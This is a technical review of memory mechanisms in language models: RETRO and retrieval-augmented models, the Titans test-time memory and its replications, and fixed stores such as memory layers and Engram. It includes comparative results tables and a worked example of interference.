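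RETRO became known for matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, while using 25 times fewer parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues reported comparable performance on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Their RETRO model with 7.5 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 on 13 of the 16 parts of the Pile for which they list results. Retrieval can't explain all of this, because their 7-billion-parameter transformer without retrieval also did better than GPT-3 on nine of the 16.

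Jurassic-1, a model from AI21 Labs with 178 billion parameters, was a stronger baseline. The plain transformer beat it on two parts of the Pile and RETRO beat it on ten, so retrieval accounted for most of RETRO's wins in this comparison. The benefit varied widely. Retrieval cut bits per byte from 0.42 to 0.20 on computer code from GitHub and from 0.80 to 0.40 on old books from Project Gutenberg. It made almost no difference on mathematics problems (1.18 to 1.16) or chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system (1.20 to 1.18). Code and classic books exist in many copies, so the store is likely to contain the passage itself or something close to it.

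### How much of the gain is copying

This pattern led to the main criticism of RETRO, that the model can score well by copying test text that also occurs in the store. In an extreme case, retrieval from the full store reduced the largest model's perplexity on Wikitext103 from 10.65 to 2.22. Borgeaud and colleagues had removed the test articles and any training document that closely resembled one, but other pages quoted or repeated parts of them. The improvement was much smaller on the Wikipedia articles from September 2021, which were too new to be in the store, from 0.65 to 0.61 bits per byte.

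Borgeaud and colleagues tested how much of RETRO's advantage came from copying leaked text. For each test chunk, they retrieved the ten nearest chunks in the training data and measured the longest run of tokens that the test chunk shared with any of them. They then recalculated the scores using only test chunks whose longest shared run was below a given limit. RETRO's advantage shrank as they lowered the limit, but it remained even for chunks with fewer than eight shared tokens in a row. They concluded that copying explained only a modest part of the gain, and that RETRO could generalise from its weights and the store together.

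Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, tested that conclusion by looking at single tokens instead of whole chunks. They built a RETRO model similar to the 425-million-parameter version, with a store of 52 billion tokens. For every token in the test text, they counted how many consecutive tokens, ending with that one, also appeared in the retrieved passages. A count of zero means the token did not appear in the passages. They then compared the model's loss, its average prediction error, with retrieval on and off.

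Retrieval reduced the total loss by 11%, including 42% on GitHub code and 3% on Wikipedia. Almost all of the reduction came from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved passages. For tokens with no overlap, retrieval helped with some and hurt with others, and on balance it hurt slightly. For tokens with an overlap count of five, the loss was 6% as large as for tokens with no overlap. Norlund and colleagues describe this as a "copy mode", which the model enters once the preceding tokens match a retrieved passage.

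The measurements in the two analyses are compatible. A chunk with no shared run of eight tokens can still contain many shared names and short phrases, and these could produce all the improvement that Borgeaud and colleagues saw in such chunks. Bits per byte also fell by 0.05 between a store of 900 billion tokens and the full store, which is over 40% of the whole gain. This is roughly what we would expect if much of the benefit came from finding near-copies, because a store twice as large is up to twice as likely to contain one.

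But token overlap is a broad test for copying. In the *Great Circle* example, the name "Publishers Weekly" is in the retrieved passages, so its tokens count as overlap. The model still had to pick that name out of 256 tokens at the right moment, as a memory should. The result for tokens with no overlap is more informative, because it gives no sign that the model used the passages to work out anything they didn't literally contain. Norlund and colleagues used a small model and a small store, and they suggest that larger RETRO models may do better on such tokens.

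If RETRO mostly copies, a search for matching words should suit it better than a search by BERT's vectors, which represent meaning more loosely. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues tested this in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023). They used BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. They replaced only the search method, and only after training. Perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with a search by sentence vectors and 8.95 with BM25.

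The result also shows a drawback of RETRO's frozen search. Training did not adapt the search to the model's use of the retrieved text, and BM25, a formula from the 1990s, worked better without any change to the model. Even the 1,000 nearest chunks by sentence vector included only 22% of BM25's top four. Doostmohammadi and colleagues remark that BM25 is more suitable if the store is meant to spare the model from memorising text.

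Overlap also affects whether a model learns to use the store. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's parts to a GPT model with 345 million parameters and trained ten versions, each with a different limit on how many tokens a training chunk could share with its neighbours, up to the full 64. In testing, every version received neighbours with no limit on overlap.

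Versions with a limit of 32 or lower hardly improved on a model without neighbours, even after 10,000 training steps. Versions with higher limits all reached about the same low perplexity, and those with more overlap reached it sooner. Accuracy on Natural Questions followed the same pattern. Apparently the encoder and the cross-attention receive a useful gradient only when reading the passages helps the model predict text often enough, and at first it helps mainly through copying.

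Paraphrases can also provide the overlap, without leaked text. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann had another language model paraphrase each training chunk, then replaced one of the four retrieved chunks with the paraphrase. The models then needed about 40% less training to reach their best performance, and a version with a limit of 32 that had previously failed to learn now succeeded.

These findings weaken the comparison with memory less than they weaken the claim that a small model with a large store is equal to a model 25 times its size. Copying a stored phrase when the cue matches is clearly a case of lookup. The claim about size rests on bits per byte, which is averaged over all tokens, so large gains on text that repeats the store can improve the average even if the model gains little elsewhere.

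### RETRO++, InstructRetro and GPT with pasted passages

Predicting text well is useful mainly for other tasks, which Borgeaud and colleagues had barely tested. They released neither their code nor their models, so a group led from Nvidia rebuilt RETRO with up to 9.5 billion parameters and a store of 330 billion tokens. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) compares the rebuilt RETRO with ordinary decoder-only transformers that the group trained on the same text and called GPT.

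Retrieval again lowered perplexity substantially, for example from 10.18 to 8.10 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Text generated with retrieval contained about a fifth fewer repetitions and somewhat fewer factual errors. But the largest models' average score on nine standard language tests rose only from 60.0 to 60.5. Pretraining with retrieval took about 25% more computing time.

The most consequential finding came from open-domain questions, which a model has to answer without being told where to look. Wang and colleagues gave retrieved passages to a RETRO model through the encoder, as in the original design, and to a GPT model through the prompt. They also tried a mixture, RETRO++, which puts the best passage in the prompt and the rest in the encoder. All the models received further training on the task. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

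| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, no passages | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| RETRO, passages in the encoder | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| GPT, passages in the prompt | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| RETRO++, best passage in the prompt | 54.1 | 66.7 |

On Natural Questions, moving one passage from the encoder to the prompt raised the score by 13 points. GPT, an ordinary model with the retrieved passages in its prompt, beat RETRO's original design on both sets of questions. Pretraining with retrieval helped, since RETRO++ outscored GPT, but chunked cross-attention was a poor way to give the model the most important evidence.

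Much the same group then scaled the method up in *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023). They added RETRO's parts to a GPT model with 43 billion parameters, which brought it to 48 billion, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens with retrieval from 1.2 trillion. This added 2.58% to the computing time. Unlike Borgeaud and colleagues, they let all the weights change. For comparison, they trained the original model on the same extra text without retrieval. RETRO's advantage in perplexity did not shrink between 8 and 48 billion parameters, and RETRO matched GPT models four times as large.

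Next, they trained both models to follow instructions. Suitable neighbours were not available for this data, so they switched RETRO's encoder off at this stage. In the tests that followed, every model received the relevant passages in its prompt. InstructRetro beat the comparison model by 7% on average on questions with short answers, 10% on questions with long answers and 16% on summaries. (The last average rests mostly on one dataset of government reports, where the gain was 39%. On the other two it was about 4% and 5%.)

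These figures are for InstructRetro with its encoder still switched off. Switching it on made no real difference, and on questions with short answers the gain fell slightly, from 7% to 6%. Without the encoder, the model is an ordinary decoder-only transformer that trained with retrieval and became better at using passages in its context. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the encoder, which was left out of the instruction training, but RETRO's extra parts could be removed without hurting the results.

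*GPT vs RETRO* (Ficek, Zeng and Kuchaiev, 2024) directly compared the two ways of supplying text. It tested the GPT and RETRO models from the InstructRetro project on six datasets of questions and summaries, giving both the five most relevant passages. GPT received the passages in its prompt and RETRO through chunked cross-attention. The table shows the average scores before any training on the tasks and after light training with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to a frozen model.

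| GPT parameters | GPT, untrained on task | RETRO, untrained on task | GPT with LoRA | RETRO with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 823 million | 6.5 | 8.6 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| 2.25 billion | 12.2 | 14.5 | 33.9 | 28.5 |
| 8.5 billion | 17.6 | 17.0 | 40.9 | 34.2 |
| 22 billion | 17.7 | 20.2 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| 43 billion | 17.7 | 21.8 | 43.7 | 37.4 |

Before training, RETRO scored higher than GPT at four of the five sizes, but both scored low, partly because an untrained model may give the right answer in the wrong form. After training, GPT scored five to seven points higher than RETRO at every size. Ficek and colleagues suggest that GPT had more room to improve because it had not trained with retrieval before. RETRO's shallow encoder may be another reason, and it would also explain the 13 points that RETRO++ gained.

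### Trading parameters against stored text

Chunked cross-attention may be a weak way to deliver text, but this doesn't settle how much a store of text can replace parameters and training. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied this question by pasting retrieved passages into the prompt. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built stores of different sizes from the same collection, using either documents the models had never seen or documents from their training data. A frozen retriever supplied five passages for each question in nine test sets.

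Their main measure was how strongly a model expected the correct answer, expressed as a perplexity. To the results they fitted the formula

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C (N/10⁹)^(−δ) (D/10N)^(−ζ) log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store. P(N, D) is the error without retrieval, which falls as the model and its training data grow. The rest of the formula gives the reduction due to retrieval. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more, and if ζ is positive, models with less training for their size gain more. If both were zero, the same store would help every model equally. The constants C, η, δ and ζ have separate values for each set of questions.

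Both δ and ζ were positive on seven of the nine sets. The exceptions were CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which depend more on reasoning. On one of the seven, a set of science questions called SciQ, the uncertainty range for ζ included zero. For Natural Questions, δ was about 0.60 and ζ about 0.26. According to the formula, a model with a tenth of the parameters and the same number of training tokens per parameter gains about four times as much from the same store (10^0.60 ≈ 4). A model of the same size with a tenth of the training gains about 1.8 times as much. The formula had an average error of 6% on combinations of model and training data that Singh and colleagues had held out, and an error of 11% on held-out model sizes.

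The pattern reverses for accuracy, which matters more in use. On most of the multiple-choice sets, retrieval improved accuracy more for larger and better-trained models. It raised the probability that small models gave the correct answer, but often not enough relative to the wrong answers to change their choice. So a store can't simply replace the parameters a small model lacks, even where the perplexity of the correct answer suggests that it can.

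The benefit also levelled off early. In the median case, a store with one token per parameter gave 91% of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed, and stores up to 20 times that size added little. By contrast, RETRO's largest model gained almost nothing from the first few billion tokens in its store and a great deal from the last 850 billion. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Borgeaud and colleagues scored every token of ordinary web text, for which a larger store keeps providing more matching passages, while Singh and colleagues scored only short answers. Singh and colleagues' largest store was also about a hundredth the size of RETRO's, so they could not have seen such a late gain.

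For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving documents from their own training data provided 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving unseen documents. Models evidently don't retain all of their training text in a usable form, and giving them the text again makes up for part of the loss. This supports Borgeaud and colleagues' original idea of storing some information outside the model, although Singh and colleagues' models read the retrieved text in a simpler way.

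### What became of the design

Retrieval spread widely after 2021, but mostly as retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a store and pastes the results into the prompt. In 2024, Ficek and colleagues called this method popular and described building retrieval into a model's training as much less explored. One reason for the difference is that pasting works with any model whose context window can hold the passages. When RETRO appeared, its sequences of 2,048 tokens left little room for them. Context windows now reach up to a million tokens, so space is much less of a constraint, and researchers ask whether a long prompt can replace retrieval altogether.

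RETRO needs a complete chunk of 64 tokens before it can search, so a shorter question would get no passages. Wang and colleagues therefore padded short inputs with blank tokens on the left. They also found that searching only once per chunk made answers less accurate, and that searching more often took more computing time.

Researchers still use the design in experiments with small models, as Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann did in 2025. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) uses a different form of RETRO's central idea, that a model can read from chunks encoded outside its own context. Its system has cross-attention to chunks encoded in advance, but selects them with the model's own queries instead of a separate frozen search.

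## Titans: a memory that learns while the model runs

RETRO's store and the key-value cache both grow with the amount of text. In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) proposed using a small neural network inside the model as a fixed-size store. The network's weights keep changing as the model reads.

Behrouz and colleagues accept that attention is an accurate memory, because it keeps every key and value without compressing them. But the computation it needs on long texts limits how much it can cover. They therefore class attention as a short-term memory and argue that a model needs a separate long-term memory for text that has left the attention window.

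Linear attention, described earlier, already stores key-value pairs in a single matrix of fixed size. Behrouz and colleagues object that the pairs accumulate until they exceed the matrix's capacity, and that a matrix can capture only linear relations between keys and values. Their memory mainly stores what it can't yet predict, can erase old content, and usually has two or more layers.

### How the memory writes and reads

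As in attention, trained matrices turn each token's vector xₜ into a key kₜ, a value vₜ and a query qₜ. The memory M is a network that takes a key as input and should return the matching value. Its error on the current token is

ℓ(M; xₜ) = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

The memory reduces this error with a step of gradient descent, the method that ordinary training uses:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ stands for the memory's weights after token t, and θₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which a change of the weights would increase the error fastest, so subtracting it lowers the error. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", by analogy with the finding that people remember events that violate their expectations. It is zero if the memory already returns the right value, and it tends to be large if the output is far off. (They describe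 it as a gradient with respect to the input, but the formula requires the gradient with respect to the memory's weights.)

This rule has a weakness. After a few surprising tokens the gradient can become very small, and the memory may then miss important information that follows. Behrouz and colleagues therefore let part of each update carry over to the next token, and they add a term for forgetting:

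Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

ηₜ sets how much of the previous update carries over, and αₜ sets how much of the memory to erase, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. In optimisation, these two additions are called momentum and weight decay. The model computes θₜ, ηₜ and αₜ from the current token, so it can, for example, drop the carried-over surprise when the subject changes.

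To read, the model passes the query through the network, yₜ = M(qₜ), without changing any weights.

Ordinary training sets the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and the parts that compute θₜ, ηₜ and αₜ. These stay fixed when the model is in use, and only M changes. As in the Neural Turing Machine, training can shape how the model writes to its memory as well as how it reads from it.

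Updating the memory after every token would be slow on current hardware, so Behrouz and colleagues divide the text into chunks. They compute all the gradients in a chunk from the memory's state at the start of that chunk.

### A worked example of interference

A memory of fixed size has to store new pairs in the same weights as old ones. The effect is easiest to see if M is a 2×2 matrix that starts at zero, with no momentum or forgetting. Treating keys and values as columns, the gradient is 2(Mk − v)kᵀ. With a learning rate of 0.5, the factor of 2 cancels and the update becomes

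M ← M + (v − Mk)kᵀ

This is the delta rule, which predates Titans by decades. It adds only the difference between the desired value and the value the memory already returns.

1. **Store k = (1, 0) with v = (2, 1).** The empty memory returns (0, 0), so the difference is (2, 1). The rows of M become (2, 0) and (1, 0).
2. **Store k = (0.6, 0.8) with v = (0, 1).** The memory returns (1.2, 0.6) for this key, so the difference is (−1.2, 0.4). The rows of M become (1.28, −0.96) and (1.24, 0.32).
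3. **Read both keys.** The key (0.6, 0.8) returns exactly (0, 1), but the key (1, 0) now returns (1.28, 1.24) instead of (2, 1).

The later write changed the older value by (−0.72, 0.24), which is the difference (−1.2, 0.4) multiplied by 0.6, the dot product of the two keys. If the keys were perpendicular, their dot product would be zero and the older value would not change. But a space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular keys, and a long text has far more tokens than that.

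Attention avoids most of this interference because it keeps the pairs separate. Ignoring the division by √d, a query of (10, 0) gives the two keys scores of 10 and 6 and weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the read returns about (1.96, 1.00). Linear attention does worse than the delta rule here because it simply adds the two pairs. The resulting matrix returns (2, 1.6) for the older key and (1.2, 1.6) for the newer one, and both are wrong. A Titans memory would produce the same matrix if both tokens fell in one chunk, since it would compute both gradients from the empty memory.

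Momentum and forgetting do not remove the interference. With η = 0.1, the memory returns (1.48, 1.34) for the older key, which is closer to that key's original value, but (0.12, 1.06) for the newer one. With α = 0.1 and no momentum, it returns (1.08, 1.14) for the older key and (−0.12, 0.94) for the newer one. The model has to learn when to favour older or newer content.

A deeper network can separate keys that interfere with each other in a matrix, but its writes still change the same weights. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a Titans model whose vectors had 128 numbers. The model learned sets of 10, 25 and 50 facts until its training error showed that it had stored them all. It then produced the correct answer for only 0% to 40% of them, and chose the right option 45% to 85% of the time in a multiple-choice test. The paper proposes a rival store, which looks facts up by an exact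 address and scored 100%, and its Titans model was tiny. The result is therefore better evidence that interference occurs than of how severe it would be in a large model.

### Three ways of joining the memory to attention

Behrouz and colleagues tried three arrangements:

- **Memory as context.** The model splits the text into segments. Each segment first queries the memory, and the model places the results in front of the segment's own tokens. Attention then covers both, so it can use or ignore what the memory returned. The output of attention, rather than the raw text, updates the memory.
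- **Memory as a gate.** Attention over a sliding window of recent tokens and the memory process the same input side by side. A gate, which multiplies the two outputs after rescaling them, combines the results.
- **Memory as a layer.** The input passes through the memory and then through sliding-window attention. Most earlier hybrids of attention and recurrent layers stack their layers in this way.

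All three also place a few trained vectors in front of the input. These "persistent memory" vectors hold knowledge about the task and don't change while the model runs. Behrouz and colleagues also tested the memory without attention, reasoning that a long-term memory should work even without the short-term one.

### Results from 170 million to 760 million parameters

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170, 340, 400 and 760 million parameters, which are small by the standards of 2025. They trained the largest on 30 billion tokens and the others on 15 billion. The table compares models of the largest size by perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on eight tests of language and common sense. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent model that uses the delta rule with forgetting.

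| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 25.21 | 48.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 21.18 | 49.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 19.88 | 51.4% |
| Titans, memory alone | 20.04 | 51.5% |
| Titans, memory as context | 19.93 | 52.5% |
| Titans, memory as a gate | 18.61 | 52.5% |
| Titans, memory as a layer | 19.07 | 50.9% |

The memory alone beat the transformer by a clear margin and Gated DeltaNet by a smaller one. Behrouz and colleagues state that all three combined designs beat the existing hybrids. But compared with Gated DeltaNet with attention at this size, the layer version had lower accuracy and the context version had slightly higher perplexity.

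Long texts test the argument more directly. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the model has to retrieve one item from a long, irrelevant text. At 16,000 tokens, four times the training length, the context version found the item in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of item, while the memory alone found it in 80% to 96%. Three recurrent models scored below 6% on the two harder types. The comparison did not include a transformer with full attention, the obvious baseline for this test.

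BABILong is harder because the model has to combine facts scattered through a very long document. Behrouz and colleagues report that a small Titans model, fine-tuned on the task, beat both GPT-4 and a retrieval-augmented Llama 3.1 with about 70 times as many parameters. They took the large models' scores from the benchmark's own paper and list them separately from those of fine-tuned models, so part of the Titans model's advantage may come from training on the task.

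They also removed or replaced one part of the memory at a time:

| Version | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 27.01 | 47.8% | 92.7% |
| Single matrix instead of a deeper network | 28.49 | 47.0% | 85.3% |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 45.5% | 87.1% |
| No forgetting | 29.04 | 45.1% | 85.6% |
| No persistent vectors | 27.63 | 46.4% | 92.5% |
| With attention, memory as context | 26.67 | 48.7% | 98.0% |
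| With attention, memory as a gate | 25.70 | 48.6% | 96.7% |
| With attention, memory as a layer | 25.91 | 47.9% | 96.9% |

Depth and forgetting mattered most for long texts, as expected from the argument about limited capacity. Adding attention in any of the three ways also helped on long texts, which supports the claim that the two kinds of memory complement each other. But a deeper memory slows training, roughly in proportion to its number of layers.

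### Titans Revisited

Google published no code with the paper, and the description left several choices open. In *Titans Revisited* (October 2025), Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri built their own version, mainly of the memory-as-context design, and tested it on three tasks.

In the language task, models had to fill in hidden words in news articles. Titans processed the 128-token sequences in chunks of 32 tokens, while a standard BERT-type transformer processed them whole. Titans had an F1 score of 4.31%, compared with 4.20% for the standard transformer. Without its memory, Titans scored 3.99%. Di Nepi and colleagues conclude that splitting the text into chunks lowers performance and that the memory makes up for the loss. Larger chunks gave better results but required more computation.

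The pattern was clearer when models had to predict the next film a user would watch. They were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right film always comes first in the model's list and falls as the right film ranks lower. Titans without memory or persistent vectors scored 0.342, the full version scored 0.437, and BERT4Rec, an established model that doesn't split the viewing history into chunks, scored 0.445. In forecasting the temperatures of electrical transformers, the memory alone slightly beat two established models, though its error was higher than Behrouz and colleagues had reported for the same data.

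Di Nepi and colleagues also tested whether the memory could keep improving a finished model. They froze everything except the memory's weights and let these update on new articles. After 50 passes through the data, F1 and accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and they then slowly got worse, possibly because the frozen matrices kept producing keys and values for a memory that had since changed. The result counts against the idea that such a memory lets a deployed model keep gaining general skill. It is weaker evidence about whether the memory can carry a detail from one part of a document to another, which is its main purpose in Titans.

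All of these tests were small. The longest sequences had 512 tokens, whereas Behrouz and colleagues claim that Titans works beyond 2 million. A window of a few thousand tokens could hold any sequence in the replication whole, and the memory was useful largely because Di Nepi and colleagues had cut them into pieces.

### Shorter attention windows can improve the memory

*Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (Cabannes, Beck and colleagues, 2025) found that a longer attention window does not always help a model that combines attention with memory. The models alternated sliding-window attention with xLSTM layers, each of which stores key-value pairs in a matrix and uses gates to forget. Unlike Titans, these layers do not use gradient steps. The models had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on sequences of 16,000 tokens, with attention windows of 128 to 2,048 tokens.

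The longest window gave the best perplexity and the best average on short tasks, 40.9% against 39.8% for the shortest. But in needle tests on long texts, the model with the longest window deteriorated most. Cabannes and colleagues explain that attention over a long window can supply most of what the model needs during training, so the recurrent layers get little training in carrying information further. When they switched randomly between windows of 128 and 2,048 tokens during training, the model did well on both short and long texts.

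A weak result from a hybrid may therefore reflect its training rather than its memory's capacity, which matters when interpreting the larger tests that followed.

### Test-time training at 3 billion parameters

Titans belongs to a family of methods called test-time training, in which some of a model's weights keep training on the text it receives. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models with up to 3 billion parameters. It trains the weights to predict the next token rather than to map keys to values, as Titans does.

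TTT-E2E uses attention over a window of 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of its layers. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward network that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. Training prepares the initial weights for these updates by minimising the model's error after updating, rather than before.

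TTT-E2E had a slightly lower average prediction error than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it processed text 2.7 times as fast. However, training on sequences of 8,000 tokens took 3.4 times as long as with full attention. In a 24-layer model, updating six layers provided enough storage to match the way full attention improves with longer contexts, but updating one or three did not.

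The result was very different on needle tests. The table shows how often each model retrieved a passkey and, in the last column, the share of the text that fits in the attention window. Tandon and colleagues describe the "key-value memory" baseline as similar in construction to Titans.

| Length in tokens | Full attention | Window only | Key-value memory | TTT-E2E | Text in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
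| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 50% | 43% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 26% | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 6% |

The scores for both updated memories are close to or below the share of the text in the window, as we would expect if the models found the passkey only when attention could still reach it and the updated weights contributed nothing. Tandon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of compression, which discards details that seem irrelevant. They compare this to how a student forgets a lecturer's first word but keeps the intuition.

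This contrasts sharply with the 95% or more that Behrouz and colleagues reported at 16,000 tokens. The two groups used different implementations, and the training may also matter. Tandon and colleagues trained their models mostly on sequences of 8,000 tokens, the length of the attention window, and used only about 5% as many tokens to adapt them to longer texts. If Cabannes and colleagues are right, such training does little to teach a memory to store details. Nobody has settled the question by comparing the original Titans with full attention at the larger scale.

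*Memory Caching* (2026) also tested the Titans memory, without attention, in a model with more than 760 million parameters. Average accuracy was 56.8%, up from 51.6% at 760 million. It rose to 58.3% when the model could also read from saved snapshots of the memory's earlier states. The snapshots reduce the loss from overwriting, but the store grows with the text, as a key-value cache does.

### Doubts about what the updates store

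Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, question whether such a network memorises keys and values. They studied LaCT, the method behind the key-value baseline in the table above, and a related model for images. In one experiment they reversed the sign of every update, so that each step made the memory worse at returning the right value, and retrained the model from scratch. Its perplexity was 16.19, slightly better than the original 16.43. Replacing the query with the key when reading gave a perplexity of 16.18. More gradient steps on each chunk made the memory fit its pairs better but the model's predictions worse.

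A store that a model looks things up in should not behave like this. Liu and colleagues explain the results by rewriting the updates. If the memory's last layer is a matrix, the output after any number of steps has the form

o = q̂ (S₀ + Σ k̂ᵢᵀ v̂ᵢ)

which is linear attention with transformed queries, keys and values. Reversing the sign of the updates only changes the sign of v̂, and the rest of the model can learn to compensate. Updating only the last layer lowered LaCT's perplexity to 15.93, while reducing it all the way to ordinary linear attention raised it to 16.80.

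The derivation also covers Titans, but Liu and colleagues did not test it because they had no implementation. The result of their reversed-sign experiment may not hold for Titans. LaCT's loss is −⟨M(k), v⟩, which is lower when the output points in the direction of v. For the last layer, the gradient of this loss doesn't depend on the memory's current output, so reversing it stores −v instead of v. Titans uses the squared error, so its update subtracts the memory's current output, as in the worked example. Reversing that update would amplify old errors instead of correcting them.

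Linear attention also stores key-value pairs in a matrix, so a network equivalent to it could still be a memory. But the equivalence undermines the claim that the network *learns* the pairs in a way that a simpler store could not. The finding about queries is harder to reconcile with lookup, and Tandon and colleagues similarly found that a version that read with keys instead of queries had almost the same error. But both groups judged these changes to language models by average prediction error, which recall of single details hardly affects. In Titans, replacing the deep memory with a matrix reduced performance far more on long-context tests than on reasoning tests.

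Zhoubian and colleagues take an intermediate position. They think the memory interpretation still holds after the rewriting, but they would count a method as explicit memory only if it has a clearly designated store with its own updates.

### Memory fixed after training

A model can also have a large memory that never changes in use. The main example is the feed-forward network in every transformer layer. In a simplified form, its output for a vector x is

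FFN(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

where the kᵢ are the rows of one weight matrix, the vᵢ are the columns of another, and f is a simple nonlinear function. If f were softmax over all the scores, this would be attention with trained keys and values in place of ones computed from the context. Behrouz and colleagues point out this similarity to explain their persistent vectors.

On this reading, each kᵢ detects a pattern and each vᵢ supplies information associated with it. As evidence, Cheng and colleagues report that researchers have identified neurons in these networks linked to particular facts, traced the recall of facts to particular layers, and built methods such as ROME (2022) that edit a fact by changing the weights directly. Cheng and colleagues still call the idea a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

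Memory layers extend the same sum to far more slots but compute only the terms for the few slots whose keys match best. This adds capacity with very little extra computation per token. The product-key memories described earlier are one kind, and later designs include PEER, Memory+ and UltraMem.

Engram goes further and drops the search for matching keys. For each token, it works as follows:

1. **Normalise.** Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%.
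2. **Look up.** It takes the last two tokens and the last three, and applies fixed hash functions, which turn each short sequence into row numbers in large tables. It uses eight functions for each length, because different sequences can land on the same row.
3. **Filter.** It joins the retrieved vectors into one vector e and computes a key and a value from it. The model's current vector acts as the query, and their match gives a single gate between 0 and 1.
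4. **Add.** Engram multiplies the value by the gate, applies a small further transformation and adds the result to the model's vector.

The address depends only on exact tokens, so "Princess of Wales" always leads to the same rows. Content matters only at the gate, which can suppress an entry that doesn't fit the context. Cheng and colleagues cite an analysis in which an ordinary model needed about six layers to assemble "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its tokens. A lookup can replace some of that computation. Cheng and colleagues found that layer 5 of their model with Engram most resembled layer 12 of the model without it.

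They also tested how much of a model should be lookup. Their models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward networks. With the total size fixed, the models did best when Engram got 20% to 25% of the parameters that a token leaves unused. Giving nearly all of those parameters to either Engram or the experts was worse.

Switching Engram off in a trained model gives the clearest sign that it works as a memory. Scores on tests of factual knowledge fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. The model had never trained without Engram, so some of the drop may come from the disruption. But the difference between the two kinds of test suggests that the model drew facts from training largely from the table and used attention to get facts from the supplied passage.

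Engram also improved retrieval from the context, although it stores none of that context. Even when the models compared were equally good at predicting text, Engram raised accuracy from 84.2% to 97.0% on a needle-in-a-haystack test with several questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that looking up common phrases frees attention for distant text.

The five questions from the start separate these stores from the key-value cache and from Titans:

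| | Key-value cache | Titans memory | Feed-forward and memory layers | Engram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | a key and a value per token | changes to a network's weights | trained keys and values | trained vectors for short phrases |
| What writes it | the forward pass | gradient steps during use | training | training |
| How the system addresses it | query against keys | query passed through the network | token's vector against trained keys | hash of the last tokens |
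| Do training signals reach the choice? | yes | yes | yes, but in memory layers only for the selected slots | only at the gate |
| How long it lasts | usually one response | until later writes, forgetting or a reset remove it | until someone retrains or edits the model | until someone retrains or edits the model |

Only the cache and Titans can hold something the user has just said. The other stores can hold far more, and reading a new document doesn't overwrite them.

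### Writing to weights that used to be fixed

Recent work has begun to combine the two kinds. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) treats feed-forward networks as key-value memories and makes part of them writable. It freezes the matrices that detect patterns and updates the output matrix, which holds the vᵢ, after each chunk of text. Unlike Titans, the method adds no new memory network, so it can start from an existing model.

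Such a method still needs a target for the updated weights to produce. According to *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the choice of target is now the main open question, since earlier work has largely settled where and how to write. Existing methods often build the target from the activations of neighbouring tokens. The paper instead trains the weights to predict the vector that the same layer computes at the next position. *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates selective, depending on the query.

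*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) generalises the distinction between fixed and changing memory. It describes a transformer as having two extreme rates of change, because attention adapts to every token while the feed-forward networks never change after training. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories and experiences the present but can't form new lasting memories.

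Their remedy is a series of feed-forward networks that update at different intervals. The fast ones adapt quickly but soon lose what they stored, while the slow ones keep it longer, so the model can partly recover what a fast one has forgotten. A model called Hope combines this series with a version of Titans that also learns to modify its own update rule. Hope's tests include learning a new language and answering questions about a new collection of text, which come closer to testing lasting memory than finding a passkey does.

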